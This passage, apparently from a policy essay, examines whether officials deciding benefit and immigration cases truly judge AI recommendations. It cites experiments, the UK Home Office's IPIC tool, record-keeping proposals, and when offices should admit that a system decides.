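Two experiments that tested Miller's idea had conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people used six features of a house to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. Those who saw evidence for each option made better decisions than those who got a recommendation, relied less on the AI when it was wrong, and took about as long.

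Kornowicz asked people to estimate, from twenty characteristics, how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. He paid them £3, plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. He randomly assigned them to one of five groups, which received no help, a recommendation, evidence, both, or evidence that appeared only when they clicked a button. The last group was closest to Miller's proposal. Its members did not make significantly better decisions and engaged only superficially with the evidence.

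The button may explain part of the difference, because people in the house-price experiment saw basic evidence without asking for it. Kornowicz's participants also had more than three times as many features to consider and only four cases to practise on. Neither experiment used a file of letters and reports like the one an official would have.

The evidence can also reveal the AI's conclusion. Kornowicz's software produced the evidence by calculating how far each characteristic pushed the AI's estimate up or down, and displayed the results as bars. Anyone who sees five long bars on one side and two short ones on the other can work out whether the AI's estimate is high or low. Officers would need evidence from the file itself, and even then what they see would depend on what the tool retrieves. If the tool misses the note of the telephone call, Rosa will weigh the remaining documents fairly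 and still get the claim wrong.

When an AI's recommendation is good, withholding it makes people's judgments worse than they could have been. Kornowicz cites a 2019 experiment in which highlighting the relevant words in a text improved people's judgments slightly, and adding the AI's recommendation improved them further.

### Explaining agreement as well as disagreement

Simon has one more reason to agree with the system if disagreeing takes longer. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular immigration or enforcement actions, and officials accept or reject each recommendation. *Automating the hostile environment*, published by Privacy International in 2024 after a year of freedom of information requests, reported that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

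According to the Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation Service Reference Manual* (2023), an official accepts a recommendation by clicking "Accept" and then "Submit", which confirms that she has updated the main case records. To reject one, she must tick at least one reason, type an explanation and confirm. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason and an explanation. Accepted cases stay on the review screen for five days and rejected ones for twenty, so she has less time to reverse a mistaken acceptance there.

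The manual also tells officials to check the department's other systems before accepting or rejecting a recommendation. It says the explanations are for finding faults in the tool's rules or data, which is a sensible purpose. But wrong recommendations that officials accepted are also evidence of faults, and the department asks nothing about those.

The Home Office defended IPIC during a dispute over how much of the tool's documentation the department had to publish. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It said IPIC recommends only which case to work on next, never whether to grant or refuse an application. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff must enter it in another system.

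The ICO, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, accepted that account. But it was deciding whether the department could withhold information, so it didn't need to find out how carefully officials read their cases. The department's points also don't address the complaint about effort, since an office can encourage rejections and still make them more work.

Privacy International went further in August 2025 and asked the regulator to investigate. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be solely automated. The tool remains controversial. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, lists it among the AI systems that the immigration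 authorities are trying out or using. (The Home Office says IPIC applies fixed rules and is not trained, so it may not be AI in the usual sense. The difference in effort would matter just as much.)

The documents show that agreeing with a recommendation is easier than disagreeing with it. They don't include acceptance rates, and a high rate could mean either that officials accept recommendations without reading them or that most recommendations are sound.

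An office could remove the imbalance by asking the same question whichever way the officer decides. Simon could easily answer "Why did you accept?" by pasting in the system's paragraph, so a better question is "What in the file counts most against this decision, and why isn't it enough?" Rosa would answer that by writing about the doctor's letter. The question should also appear before the officer can click "Accept", because the judges in Liu's experiment who became less biased had written their reasons before deciding.

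The closest evidence that questions help comes from *Engaging with AI* (2025), in which people first worked with only AI suggestions and then with an added feature. When that feature was a set of reflective questions from the AI, people followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often, though they still tended to follow the wrong ones.

If Rosa agrees with the system on 840 of 1,000 claims and spends three minutes explaining each agreement, the explanations take 42 hours. Asking about a random tenth of them would take about four hours. It would still give Simon a reason to open his files, as long as he couldn't predict which claims he would be asked about.

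### Keeping the prompts, drafts and edits

A reviewer can check very little of this later unless the office keeps records. Suppose the software stores when an officer opened each document, what she first noted, what she typed into the AI, what it answered, and every version of the letter. Simon's record would show that he signed at 4.52 on Friday but didn't open the file until Monday morning, and that he changed two words of the system's paragraph. Rosa's would show that she wrote her note about the doctor's letter before the recommendation appeared.

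IPIC keeps part of such a record. Managers can download a spreadsheet showing who accepted or rejected each recommendation and when, along with the reasons for rejections. For an officer like Simon, it would show that he accepted the recommendation and when, but not why.

The lawsuits over the humanities grants and Krafton are the best evidence that fuller records are worth keeping. But the records in those cases exposed what people had already done, which doesn't show whether knowing that a record exists makes officers think harder.

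People whose AI use is recorded may use it less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when they knew a human resources evaluator could see how far they relied on them. The researchers had to overrule 14 percent of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted to bring their reliance down to the same level. Someone who rejects good advice to look independent makes worse decisions, and her stated reasons are no more genuine than Simon's. Others may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, which the office doesn't record. Using the records only for appeals and random checks, and keeping them out of staff appraisals, might reduce both problems.

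Storing every draft also creates more copies of people's medical details. A record of where a sentence came from doesn't show whether anyone thought about it. One officer may leave the AI's paragraph unchanged because she spent twenty minutes checking it and found nothing wrong, while another may type every word himself but copy it from the AI's text on a second screen.

### When an office should admit that the system decides

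Simon can use a chatbot to get around most of these arrangements. It can write his first note, name the strongest evidence against the decision and explain why that evidence isn't enough. The file would then be fuller, but no officer would have thought about the claim. A supervisor could pick a few claims at random and question the officers who decided them, on the same day and without a screen to consult. That is harder to fake, though it takes two people's time.

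Even if every officer is conscientious, independent judgment can make decisions worse. Rosa and the system disagreed on 160 of the 1,000 claims. If a second officer settled those disagreements as well as the second people in Berger and colleagues' data did, the office would make about 74 errors, half as many as Rosa makes alone but more than the 50 it would make by always following the system. With the newer system, which is right in 990 claims, the same procedure would produce about 50 errors, compared with 10 from always following the system. About 40 more people would get the wrong decision as a result of having officers decide for their own reasons.

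That is hard to defend for routine claims. If tests on similar claims show that officers working independently add more errors than they remove, and the law doesn't require a person to consider each case, the office should admit that the system decides. The tests need correct answers to compare against, and these can't come only from the officers' own opinions. The office can choose differently for different groups of claims, so Rosa might still decide claims from people whose conditions vary from day to day.

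An office whose officers have no time to open the files should admit that its system makes the decisions, however accurate the system is. The officers' signatures only hide this. If the system is inaccurate, admitting its role doesn't make the decisions acceptable, but it lets claimants and courts see what needs fixing. Offices have a motive to keep quiet, because in the EU people have the right to contest a decision that counts as solely automated.

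An honest refusal letter would state that a system decided the claim and that no officer has read the file. It would also state how often the system is wrong about similar claims and offer a fresh decision by an officer who can't see the system's answer.

The office would then owe the public a review of the system itself. Each month, officers could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendations, and outside experts could investigate where the officers and the system disagreed and publish error rates for different groups. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that qualified experts should test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify how well a system performs, instead of trying to explain its inner workings afterwards. The Home Office told the person who requested IPIC's documents that it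 checks the tool's data and rules once a year, using random samples. Such a check could find a broken rule, but the department would learn more if it also had officials judge some cases without the recommendation.

A review of the system can't replace an individual's right to a fresh decision, because a published accuracy of 99 percent doesn't help a claimant whose case the system gets wrong. An officer who reads her file might notice the mistake, and she might notice it herself if the office sends her the data it used.
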